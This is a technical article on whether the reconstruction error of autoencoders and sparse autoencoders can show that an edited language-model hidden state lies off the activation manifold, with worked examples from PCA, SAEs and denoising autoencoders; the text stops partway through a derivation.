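# Reconstruction error of autoencoders and sparse autoencoders as a sign that a hidden state is off-manifold

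## Why use reconstruction error to judge an edited hidden state?

AI researchers often change a neural network's internal state while it runs, which can leave the network in a state that no real input would have produced. Reconstruction error may help detect this. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input vector and then rebuilds it from the compressed form, and reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary internal states should rebuild an unusual one badly, so a large error might be a sign that the change went too far.

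### Activations and edits

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), and the next layer takes these lists as input. Each list is called an activation, or hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Concepts often correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space.

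An edit is a deliberate change to an activation, made to alter a concept that the activation represents. The simplest kind adds a vector:

$$\tilde{h} = h + m v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction that represents the concept, and $m$ sets the strength. If we want a model to write kinder restaurant reviews, $v$ could be its average activation on favourable reviews minus its average activation on unfavourable ones.

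Another kind of edit relies on a concept probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether some concept is present. The editor gradually adjusts the activation until the probe gives the desired answer, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) uses this method.

A positive result from the probe is weak evidence that the edited activation is a sensible one. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and classifies the activation as positive when the sum passes a threshold, so half of the space counts as positive. Ordinary activations occupy a tiny part of that half. Training used only ordinary activations, so it did not penalize the probe for positive results elsewhere. Penalizing the size of the edit helps only somewhat, because the region of ordinary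 activations is thin and even a small edit can leave it.

Even an edit that mixes two ordinary activations can produce an off-manifold hidden state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a disc. Suppose the ordinary activations of some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from the point $(0, r)$. The mixture $(r, r)$ lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge, although each of its coordinates is a normal value. Mixing coordinates eventually produces a point outside any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the axes.

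### What the later layers do with a strange state

The layers after the edit were trained only on states that the earlier layers produced, so training never corrected how they process other states.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie around a loop in calendar order. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, once along a curve fitted to the loop and once in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but on the straight line, which crosses the loop's empty interior, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In the same experiments,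 which also covered months, letters and ages, tokens that were not answers sometimes had more probability near the midpoint of the straight line than any single answer did.

Most concepts have a less regular shape than the week, and stronger edits tend to damage the output for them too. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's inclination towards a target concept, and their ability to answer the task coherently, as the edit grew stronger. The inclination grew at first and then levelled off. Coherence was highest with almost no edit and declined as the edit grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to activations leaving their usual region, and a formula based on that idea fits most of their curves very closely. However, the distance to the usual region is a free parameter in the formula, so the close fit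 is consistent with their explanation but doesn't confirm it.

A similar tradeoff appears in models that generate proteins. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026), stronger edits towards soluble proteins raised predicted solubility from 0.12 to 0.38, but the confidence score from a structure-prediction program fell from 0.66 to 0.32. The edited activations had moved closer to the average activation, so an abnormal state can be closer to the average than normal states usually are.

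Not every edit moves a hidden state far from normal ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports three types of intervention on Gemma 3 that left activations between 0.91 and 1.10 times their original length, within the natural variation of 0.90 to 1.11 between activations at the same positions. The edited activations also pointed in almost the same direction as the originals. But length and angle are crude measures, because a small step in a direction in which ordinary activations never vary would barely change either one.

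### The activation manifold

The activation manifold is the region of activation space that ordinary inputs produce. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, and the weekday loop is a one-dimensional example. An activation is off-manifold if it is far from the activations that ordinary inputs produce, by some stated measure of distance.

The manifold is an idealisation. Xu and colleagues assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation falls within a small distance $\epsilon$ of some low-dimensional set with high probability. The assumption does not specify the set or the size of $\epsilon$. Real activations are spread out and noisy, and they come from text in which each token depends on the ones before it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which tries to learn this geometry in order to edit along it, describes the standard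 conditions for estimating a manifold as "unverified and likely violated for LLM activations". Nobody can look up the true distance from an edited state to the manifold, so researchers want a substitute they can compute.

### Autoencoders and sparse autoencoders

A classical autoencoder compresses its input into a code with fewer numbers than the input has, so it cannot keep everything. *Are We Using Autoencoders in a Wrong Way?* (2023) gives the principle behind the proposal, which is that an autoencoder has room to represent only the variations that its training examples require. If the training data lay exactly on the weekday loop, one number (the position along the loop) would be enough to rebuild every example, and the autoencoder would not need a second number for a point's distance from the loop.

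A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, limits itself in another way. Its code is much longer than its input, but only a few entries are active at once. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, write it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

The activation $x$ goes in. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ turn it into scores, and ReLU replaces every negative score with zero, which leaves the code $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each column of the matrix $D$ is a decoder direction, a vector that the corresponding latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in proportion to its strength. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

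$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the latents, which penalizes using many of them, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers.

Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. These SAEs set a latent to zero if its score falls below a learned threshold, and their training directly penalises the number of active latents, called L0. They also add a constant vector to the reconstruction. A third design, TopK, keeps only the K highest-scoring latents on each input.

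In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a curved region. Each latent was active on its own arc, and SAEs with more latents divided the circle into finer arcs. An SAE learns a set of directions and how to combine them rather than the circle itself, and its formula doesn't confine its reconstructions to the region where it trained.

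### Measuring the error and its effect

The reconstruction error of an activation is the vector $x - \hat{x}$, and its size is the length of that vector. Some authors report the squared length instead. Neither means much alone, because activations in one layer can be many times longer than in another. The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, corrects for this by comparing the SAE with the laziest possible method, which is to return the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time:

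$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Suppose that four activations, each a single number, are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5, and their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. If the autoencoder returns 3, 4, 6 and 7, its squared errors are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the FVU is 2/20, or 0.1. Returning 5 every time would give an FVU of 1, and a perfect copy would give 0. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that FVU can exceed 1. For example, returning the four numbers in reverse order would give squared errors of 36, 4, 4 and 36, and an FVU of 80/20, or 4.

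A low total FVU can hide much higher error in most directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a total FVU of 0.047. One direction accounted for about 78% of the variance in that data, and the SAE reproduced it almost perfectly. Over all the other directions together, the FVU was 0.208. An edit in one of those other directions would therefore fall where the SAE reconstructs much less accurately than its total FVU suggests.

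All of these numbers describe the activation and its copy. To measure what an intervention does to the model's output, researchers commonly use the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities before it, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If a model's probabilities for two words change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms).

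### The proposal

The proposal is to train an autoencoder on ordinary activations only, pass the edited activation through it, and compare the reconstruction error with the errors of unedited activations. If the error is unusually high, the edited activation is treated as off-manifold.

The idea predates SAEs on language models. *Fortified Networks* (2018) applied it to the hidden layers of networks attacked with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. The paper called reconstruction error a heuristic for deviation from the manifold and warned that the theory behind it does not hold for every data distribution. More recently, Suresh and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE has learned a useful approximation of the model's activations, unexpected inputs will probably produce a high reconstruction error, many active latents, or both.

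Reconstruction error alone can miss a strange activation, because the penalty on active latents applies only during training. Afterwards, an SAE of the kind Suresh and colleagues use can switch on more latents than usual for such an activation, and the extra latents may reconstruct it quite well. The error would then look normal while L0, the number of active latents, went up.

Edits also differ from unusual inputs. A sentence full of typos still passes through all the earlier layers, so the resulting activation is one those layers can produce. An edit changes the activation directly, so the result may be one they can't produce. Success at detecting unusual sentences is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't test whether reconstruction error can be used to judge edited hidden states.

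### Distance, effect and harm

Judging an edit involves three separate questions: how far the state lies from ordinary activations, how much the edit changes the output, and whether the change is harmful. A large reconstruction error therefore does not prove that the edit was bad.

An edited hidden state's distance from the manifold does not determine how much the edit changes the output. Grant and colleagues point to the null space of a layer's weight matrix $W$, the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector gives $W(h + v) = Wh$, so if the activation reaches the rest of the network only through $W$, an edit can move it arbitrarily far off-manifold without changing the output. Conversely, replacing the activation for a "Monday" answer with the one for a "Thursday" answer changes the output but keeps the state on-manifold.

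Lieberum and colleagues note that FVU also doesn't measure how reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. In their tests, FVU was roughly comparable across sites in the network, but replacing activations with their reconstructions reduced the model's accuracy more in the residual stream (the main channel that carries information from layer to layer) than elsewhere. The direction of an error matters as well as its size, and replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction can disturb a model more than adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error.

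Whether a change is harmful depends on what the edit was for. Someone steering a model towards kinder reviews mostly wants the reviews to be readable and kind. A researcher who edits an activation to learn how the model normally works can't rely on the expected answer alone, because an off-manifold state can activate pathways that the model never uses on real inputs. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious", and distinguish them from harmless ones like the null-space example.

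How often this happens is unclear. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for edits that succeeded by pushing individual units in later layers outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on such activity. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% among edits that an optimiser had found under certain restrictions, though Liu describes these cases only as candidates. KL divergence would not detect them, because the model gave the answer the experimenter wanted.

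## When does reconstruction error equal distance from the data?

Reconstruction error equals distance from the data if the autoencoder always returns the ordinary activation nearest to its input. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the activation manifold. The distance from a point $x$ to it is the length of the shortest line from $x$ to any point $m$ of $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) = \inf_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - m\|$$

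Here inf means the smallest value, or the limit if there is no smallest one. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (Permenter and Yuan, 2023) calls the nearest point the projection of $x$. If an autoencoder computed this projection, its reconstruction error would equal the distance exactly. Ordinary training only rewards accurate reconstruction of ordinary activations, so it doesn't specify what the autoencoder should output for any other point.

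### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the simplest case. It finds the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat subspace that fits the data with the smallest total squared distance. Suppose the data have mean zero and the subspace has $d$ dimensions. Let $V$ be a matrix whose $d$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors lying in the subspace. The code and the reconstruction are

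$$z = V^\top x, \qquad \hat{x} = V V^\top x$$

The error vector $x - \hat{x}$ is perpendicular to the subspace. For any other point $y$ in the subspace, Pythagoras gives

$$\|x - y\|^2 = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|\hat{x} - y\|^2$$

so no point of the subspace is closer to $x$ than $\hat{x}$ is. The reconstruction error is therefore exactly the distance from $x$ to the subspace.

A point's position within the subspace has no effect on its reconstruction error. If $x = Vc$ for some list of coordinates $c$, then $VV^\top Vc = Vc$, because $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large $c$ is. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, use this to prove that a point can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still have zero error.

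Suppose the data fill the segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, and PCA keeps one dimension. The fitted subspace is the whole horizontal axis, and the reconstruction of $(x_1, x_2)$ is $(x_1, 0)$. The point $(0, 0.5)$ has an error of 0.5, which is also its distance from the data. The point $(5, 0)$ has an error of 0, although the nearest data point, $(1, 0)$, is 4 away. The point $(5, 0.5)$ has an error of 0.5 but is about 4.03 from the data. Editing a hidden state along a direction in the fitted subspace therefore leaves the error unchanged, however large the edit is.

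A linear neural autoencoder has the same problem. Bouman and Heskes recall that at its best solution the encoder applies $V^\top$ followed by an invertible matrix, and the decoder undoes that matrix before applying $V$. The reconstruction is therefore $VV^\top x$ again.

### Same training error, different answers elsewhere

Nonlinear autoencoders can do better, but training on ordinary data doesn't ensure that they will. For example, the following three autoencoders all reconstruct every point of the segment perfectly. They all return 0 as the second coordinate but compute the first differently. The linear one returns $x_1$. The second has one latent, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1)$, and returns $z - 1$. The third has two latents, $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, and returns $z_1 - z_2 - 1$.

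| Point | Distance from the data | Error, linear | Error, one ReLU latent | Error, two ReLU latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(5, 0)$ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $(-5, 0)$ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The version with two ReLU latents computes the projection onto the segment, so its error is the true distance everywhere. The other two give the wrong distance beyond one or both ends of the segment. All three have zero training loss, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the correct one. Bouman and Heskes give a similar example with a single ReLU latent and data on a diagonal line. In practice, trained networks also reconstruct some outliers with similarly low error.

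### What the decoder can output

Whatever an autoencoder's design, its reconstruction has to be something the decoder can output. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all such outputs, over every possible code. Since $\hat{x}$ is in $\mathcal{R}$,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \ge \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{R})$$

Reconstruction error is an upper bound on the distance to $\mathcal{R}$, the set of decoder outputs, and equals that distance when the encoder finds the code of the nearest point in $\mathcal{R}$. This set can differ from the data, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, point out in a footnote to their definition of an SAE.

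The output set may be larger than the data. In the example, PCA's output set is an infinite line, while the data stop at $-1$ and $1$. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) argue in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* that this mismatch causes reconstruction error to miss outliers that lie close to the learned surface but far from any training example.

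Reconstruction error can differ from distance to the data even when the number of latents equals the dimension of the data. This happened with the segment, which is one-dimensional, when PCA used one latent. Matching the dimension may still help detect outliers. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) explains that too few latents can't describe the data, while too many make outliers easier to rebuild, so one would expect detection to be best when the two numbers match.

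It can also fail in the opposite way, because the output set may miss part of the data. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) studies this with circles and spheres. A single latent is not enough for a loop like the one the weekdays form, even though a point on a circle has only one degree of freedom, its angle. The angle has to jump from 360 degrees back to 0 somewhere, and a standard neural encoder is continuous, so it cannot make that jump.

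Suppose the data form a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder has a single latent, whose value $f(x)$ is continuous. Let $h(x) = f(x) - f(-x)$ be the difference between its values at opposite points. Moving halfway round the circle changes $h(x)$ to $h(-x) = -h(x)$, so by continuity $h$ must be zero somewhere along the way. The two opposite points there have the same code and therefore the same reconstruction. They are 2 apart, so at least one of them has an error of 1 or more, which is no better than if the decoder always returned the centre of the circle. Yet that point lies on the circle, so its distance from the data is 0.

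With a second latent, the autoencoder could rebuild the whole circle, but also the rest of the plane, including the centre, which is 1 away from all the data. Batson and colleagues argue that extra latents do not solve the problem. They also note that once there are as many latents as input numbers, a network that copies any input achieves the lowest possible loss, and its error is zero everywhere. Suresh and colleagues' SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 16 times as many latents as input numbers, so only its sparsity keeps it from copying any input.

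### The output set of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of a few decoder directions with non-negative weights. If at most $K$ latents can be active, the output set is

$$\mathcal{R}_K = \Big\{\, b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i \;:\; |S| \le K,\; z_i \ge 0 \,\Big\}$$

where $d_i$ is a decoder direction, $S$ is the set of active latents, and $b$ is the constant vector that some SAEs add. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this as a sparse non-negative span, or cone. The word cone matters here, because a cone has no outer edge. If the decoder can output some vector, it can also output $b$ plus a hundred times that vector's difference from $b$. Ordinary activations don't extend indefinitely like this, so $\mathcal{R}_K$ is bound to contain points far from them.

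Suppose an SAE has three decoder directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with $b = 0$. If only one latent can be active, the output set is three rays from the origin. If two can be active, it is the entire plane, because every point lies between two neighbouring directions. The SAE could then reconstruct a circle around the origin, but its decoder could produce the circle's empty centre equally well.

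A TopK SAE with $K = 50$ and 65,536 latents can combine its latents in about $10^{176}$ ways. Nearly all of these combinations never occur on real text, but the output set includes all of them. An ordinary ReLU SAE doesn't limit how many latents can be active, so its output set contains every non-negative combination of its directions. This set is the whole activation space unless all the directions lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. If it is the whole space, $\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{R})$ is zero for every $x$, and any reconstruction error comes from the encoder.

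The encoder makes errors because it computes each latent from a single weighted sum and doesn't search for the best combination. Suppose that in the three-direction example each direction has length 1, and the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the input. For the input $d_1$, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. For the input $d_1 + d_2$, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is only half as long as the input. The error is 0.5, although the code $(1, 1, 0)$ would have given no error. Doubling every score would correct this reconstruction, but the input $d_1$ would then be reconstructed as $2d_1$.

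An SAE can have a sizeable error on an activation that its own decoder could have rebuilt exactly, because its encoder may miss the best code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a standard SAE encoder can't always find that code. Their proof covers data made from up to $K$ directions at a time, with $K$ at least 2 and more directions than dimensions, under conditions that let a slower algorithm recover the correct codes. The encoder's shortfall is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap disappears only when the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for each activation.

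An SAE also behaves locally like a linear autoencoder. While the set of active latents $S$ stays the same, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = A_S x + c_S$, with a fixed matrix $A_S$ and a fixed vector $c_S$. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that, for TopK SAEs and the JumpReLU SAEs used in Gemma Scope, the inputs that share a set of active latents form a convex region with flat sides. Within such a region, moving the activation in a direction $v$ with $A_S v = v$ leaves the error unchanged, just as moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(5, 0)$ did with PCA. The error along $v$ can change only once a latent switches on or off, and some of these regions are unbounded.

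*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes the nonlinearities of SAEs as projections onto sets of allowed codes. For example, ReLU turns the scores $(-2, 3)$ into $(0, 3)$, the nearest pair with no negative entries. This doesn't make reconstruction error equal distance from the data, because the encoder and decoder matrices stretch some directions and shrink others. The nearest code therefore need not decode to the nearest point among activations, let alone the nearest ordinary activation.

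Bhalla and colleagues show that an SAE can represent a curved manifold in two ways. It can "capture" the manifold with a small fixed group of latents whose directions span a subspace containing all of it, or "tile" the manifold with latents that are each active on a short stretch. Capture is neater for interpreting the latents, but it makes reconstruction error a poor measure of distance for the same reason as PCA, because the subspace that contains a circle also contains its centre. The SAEs in their experiments mostly mixed the two solutions, and the researchers concluded that low reconstruction error alone does not guarantee that an SAE recovers the manifold coherently.

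### From error to distance

The triangle inequality gives a relationship between error and distance that holds for any autoencoder. For every point $m$ of the manifold,

$$\|x - m\| \le \|x - \hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x} - m\|$$

Choosing $m$ as close to $\hat{x}$ as possible shows that $x$ is at most $\|x - \hat{x}\|$ further from the manifold than its reconstruction is. The same argument with $x$ and $\hat{x}$ exchanged shows that it is at most that much closer. Together,

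$$\big|\, \mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) - \mathrm{dist}(\hat{x}, \mathcal{M}) \,\big| \le \|x - \hat{x}\|$$

A small error means that the activation and its reconstruction are about equally far from the manifold. With an error of 0.1, the activation is within 0.1 of the manifold if the reconstruction lies on it, but between 3.9 and 4.1 away if the reconstruction is 4 away. A small error therefore shows that the activation is near the manifold only when the reconstruction is near it too, but the reconstruction's distance is unknown as well.

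A large error is even less informative. If the reconstruction lies on the manifold and the error is 10, the inequality allows any distance from 0 to 10. The circle with one latent shows that the distance can be 0, since a point on the circle had an error of at least 1.

A large error does imply distance under two extra conditions. Write $r(x)$ for the reconstruction of $x$. Suppose that no point of the manifold has an error above $\epsilon$, and that changing the input by some amount never changes the reconstruction by more than $L$ times that amount. If $m$ is the point of the manifold nearest to $x$, then

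$$\|x - r(x)\| \le \|x - m\| + \|m - r(m)\| + \|r(m) - r(x)\| \le (1 + L)\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) + \epsilon$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) \ge \frac{\|x - r(x)\| - \epsilon}{1 + L}$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $L = 1$, a reconstruction error of 3 implies that the activation is at least 1 away from the manifold. With $L = 9$, the same error implies a distance of only at least 0.2.

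SAEs make both conditions hard to meet. The value of $\epsilon$ has to cover the worst-reconstructed ordinary activation, whereas FVU is an average over many. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs also have no finite $L$, because their reconstructions can jump when the input barely moves. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent goes straight from zero to its threshold value, and in a TopK SAE, a tiny change in the scores can replace one active latent with another. These jumps may be too small or too rare to matter much in practice, but they rule out a guarantee of this kind.

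### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder is a better candidate, because its training includes points away from the data. Each training step takes a data point, adds random noise to it, and penalises the squared difference between the network's output and the original, clean point. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the best possible network of this kind does. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of the data, which is high where data points are common, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. For small $\sigma$,

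$$r(x) - x \approx \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log p(x)$ points in the direction where the log density rises most steeply, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The network moves each input slightly up this gradient, towards regions where data are more common.

The result follows in a few steps. The best guess under squared error is an average of all the clean points that could have produced $x$, weighted by how likely each one is:

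$$r(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[p(x - \varepsilon)\,(x - \varepsilon)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[p(x - \varepsilon)\big]}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon$ averages over it. Subtracting $x$ leaves $-\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[p(x-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$ in the numerator. When the noise is small, $p(x - \varepsilon)$ is approximately $p(x) - \nabla p(x) \cdot \varepsilon$. The $p(x)$ term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, so the numerator is approximately $\sigma^2 \nabla p(x)$. The denominator is approximately $p(x)$. Dividing gives approximately $\sigma^2 \nabla p(x) / p(x) = \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x)$.

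So the size of the error measures a slope rather than a distance. It is zero wherever the density is flat, at the bottoms of valleys as well as the tops of peaks. Suppose the data form two equal Gaussian clusters on a line, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. At the midpoint, the density is less than a thousandth of its peak value, but the error is zero because the pulls from the two clusters cancel. An edit to a hidden state that stops halfway between two concepts could land at such a point.

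Alain and Bengio trained an autoencoder on points along a spiral. The reconstruction error was close to zero near the spiral, but also halfway between neighbouring arms. Earlier work had treated reconstruction error as an energy, a quantity that is low where data are likely and high elsewhere. Their result contradicts this view, because the error approximates the slope of the energy.

The slope of the log density can decrease with distance. If the density on a line is proportional to $1/(1 + x^2)$, the slope has size 1 at $x = 1$ and about 0.2 at $x = 10$, so the farther point has the smaller reconstruction error.

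The theorem also assumes a network with unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training, under squared error and Gaussian noise. The density must be above zero at $x$, so if the data lie exactly on a thin manifold, the small-noise formula does not apply to points off it. How small $\sigma$ must be may vary from point to point. Alain and Bengio show a practical version of this problem in another network trained on the spiral with very little noise. The network worked near the spiral, but its outputs further away were erratic because almost no training examples fell there.

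### When denoising does measure distance

An exact version of the formula holds for noise of any size. It replaces $p$ with $p_\sigma$, the density of the data after the noise has been added:

$$r(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(x)$$

If the data have a sharp edge and $x$ lies many $\sigma$ outside it, $\log p_\sigma(x)$ behaves roughly like $-\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M})^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Its gradient has length $\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{M}) / \sigma^2$, and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ leaves the distance. The same network's reconstruction error can therefore reflect the slope of the log density where the density changes gently, and the distance to the data where the density drops off sharply.

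In the segment example, if the data are uniform between $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the ideal denoiser maps $(5, 0)$ to about $(0.998, 0)$. The error is almost exactly 4, which is the point's distance from the segment, whereas PCA gave an error of 0.

*Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that if the data fill a bounded convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), with density between two positive constants, the ideal denoiser's output is within a constant times $\sigma$ of the projection, wherever $x$ is. For a curved manifold, it proves a similar result only for small noise and points near the manifold, and how near they must be depends on how sharply the manifold curves. For Gaussian data in a flat subspace, the output approaches the projection onto the whole subspace as the noise shrinks. A Gaussian has positive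 density everywhere in the subspace, so in that limit a point in the subspace has no error however far it is from the mean, just as with PCA.

Whether a denoiser approximates the projection also depends on the noise level. Permenter and Yuan argue that it does so when the total length of the noise is close to the distance between $x$ and the data. Noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $n$ coordinates has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so for an activation of 4,096 numbers, $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a length of about 6.4. Someone scoring an edit doesn't know the distance in advance, so a denoiser with one fixed noise level could work for some edits and not others. Points exactly between two parts of the data remain an exception, and Permenter and Yuan list them among the cases that their bound for the ideal denoiser does not cover.

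### Why the result does not cover standard SAEs

A standard SAE trains on clean activations, so nothing in its loss trains it to move a displaced activation back. Alain and Bengio proved a version of their theorem for autoencoders trained without noise, but the loss there penalizes strong responses to small changes in the input, whereas an SAE's loss penalizes active latents. They noted that sparse autoencoders also balance accuracy against a penalty and thought these might show a similar pattern, but left the question open.

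An SAE's structure can also prevent its reconstruction error from being a gradient. If $r(x) - x$ is the gradient of some function, the matrix of its derivatives must be symmetric. With one active latent that has encoder weights $w$ and decoder direction $d$, the derivative of the reconstruction is $d w^\top$, which is symmetric only if $w$ and $d$ are parallel. Most SAEs learn the two separately, so they need not be parallel. This objection isn't decisive, because Alain and Bengio got better results on the spiral with separate encoder and decoder weights, even though the error vectors could then only approximate a gradient.

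A one-latent example shows more directly that SAE error need not depend on the density at all. Suppose every activation is $x = t d$, where $d$ has length 1 and $t$ is positive, and the decoder direction is $d$. For each activation the loss is

$$(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$, provided $t$ is larger than $\lambda/2$. An encoder with weights $d$ and bias $-\lambda/2$ computes this exactly. The error is then $\lambda/2$ for every such activation, at peaks, slopes and valleys of the density alike. If an edit moves the activation sideways by a distance $s$, perpendicular to $d$, the error rises to $\sqrt{s^2 + \lambda^2/4}$. If the edit moves it outwards along $d$, the error stays at $\lambda/2$, however far beyond the data it goes.

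## Why do autoencoders reconstruct some abnormal inputs well?

Engineers used reconstruction error to detect abnormal inputs long before anyone considered it for edited hidden states. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) cites work from 1995 and applications from video surveillance to medical diagnosis. As with edits, the assumption was that an autoencoder reconstructs inputs poorly if they are unlike its training data, so an input counted as abnormal if its error exceeded a threshold. The paper uses the term "outlier reconstruction" for cases where this assumption fails and an input unlike the training data has an error below the threshold.

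Most studies measure detection with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, abnormal inputs usually have lower scores than normal ones.

### Abnormal digits with normal errors

Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one digit from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and used the other nine digits as abnormal inputs. With zeros as the normal digit and 16 latents, some of the other digits had lower reconstruction errors than 48% or more of the test zeros, so any threshold that rejected those digits would also have rejected those zeros.

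Such digits were exceptions for this autoencoder, which had an AUC of 0.979. Detection was harder when other digits were the normal class. With eights, the best AUC from reconstruction error alone was 0.778.

Denouden and colleagues argue that autoencoders reconstruct some abnormal inputs well because the decoder can produce outputs unlike the training data. Suppose an autoencoder is trained on images of zeros, and one latent controls the zero's width. The training images would use only a moderate range of values, but an extreme value might produce a zero so narrow that it looks like a 1. The autoencoder could then reconstruct a 1 quite well without having trained on one.

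### From linear autoencoders to ReLU networks

Bouman and Heskes describe points far from the training data that a linear autoencoder reconstructs with zero error. We can construct one by projecting the training examples onto the fitted subspace, starting from a projected example at the outer edge, and adding a vector $c$ that lies in the subspace and points directly away from the other projected examples. The resulting point is at least $\|c\|$ away from every training example. Bias terms don't remove these points, because the best ones only subtract the mean of the data and add it back.

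Like an SAE, a ReLU network is linear until a unit switches on or off, and along a straight line away from the data the units eventually stop switching. Let $x$ be a point past the last switch, $v$ the direction of travel (with length 1) and $r$ the reconstruction. There is then a fixed matrix $J$ such that, for every further distance $t$,

$$(x + tv) - r(x + tv) = \big(x - r(x)\big) + t\,(v - Jv)$$

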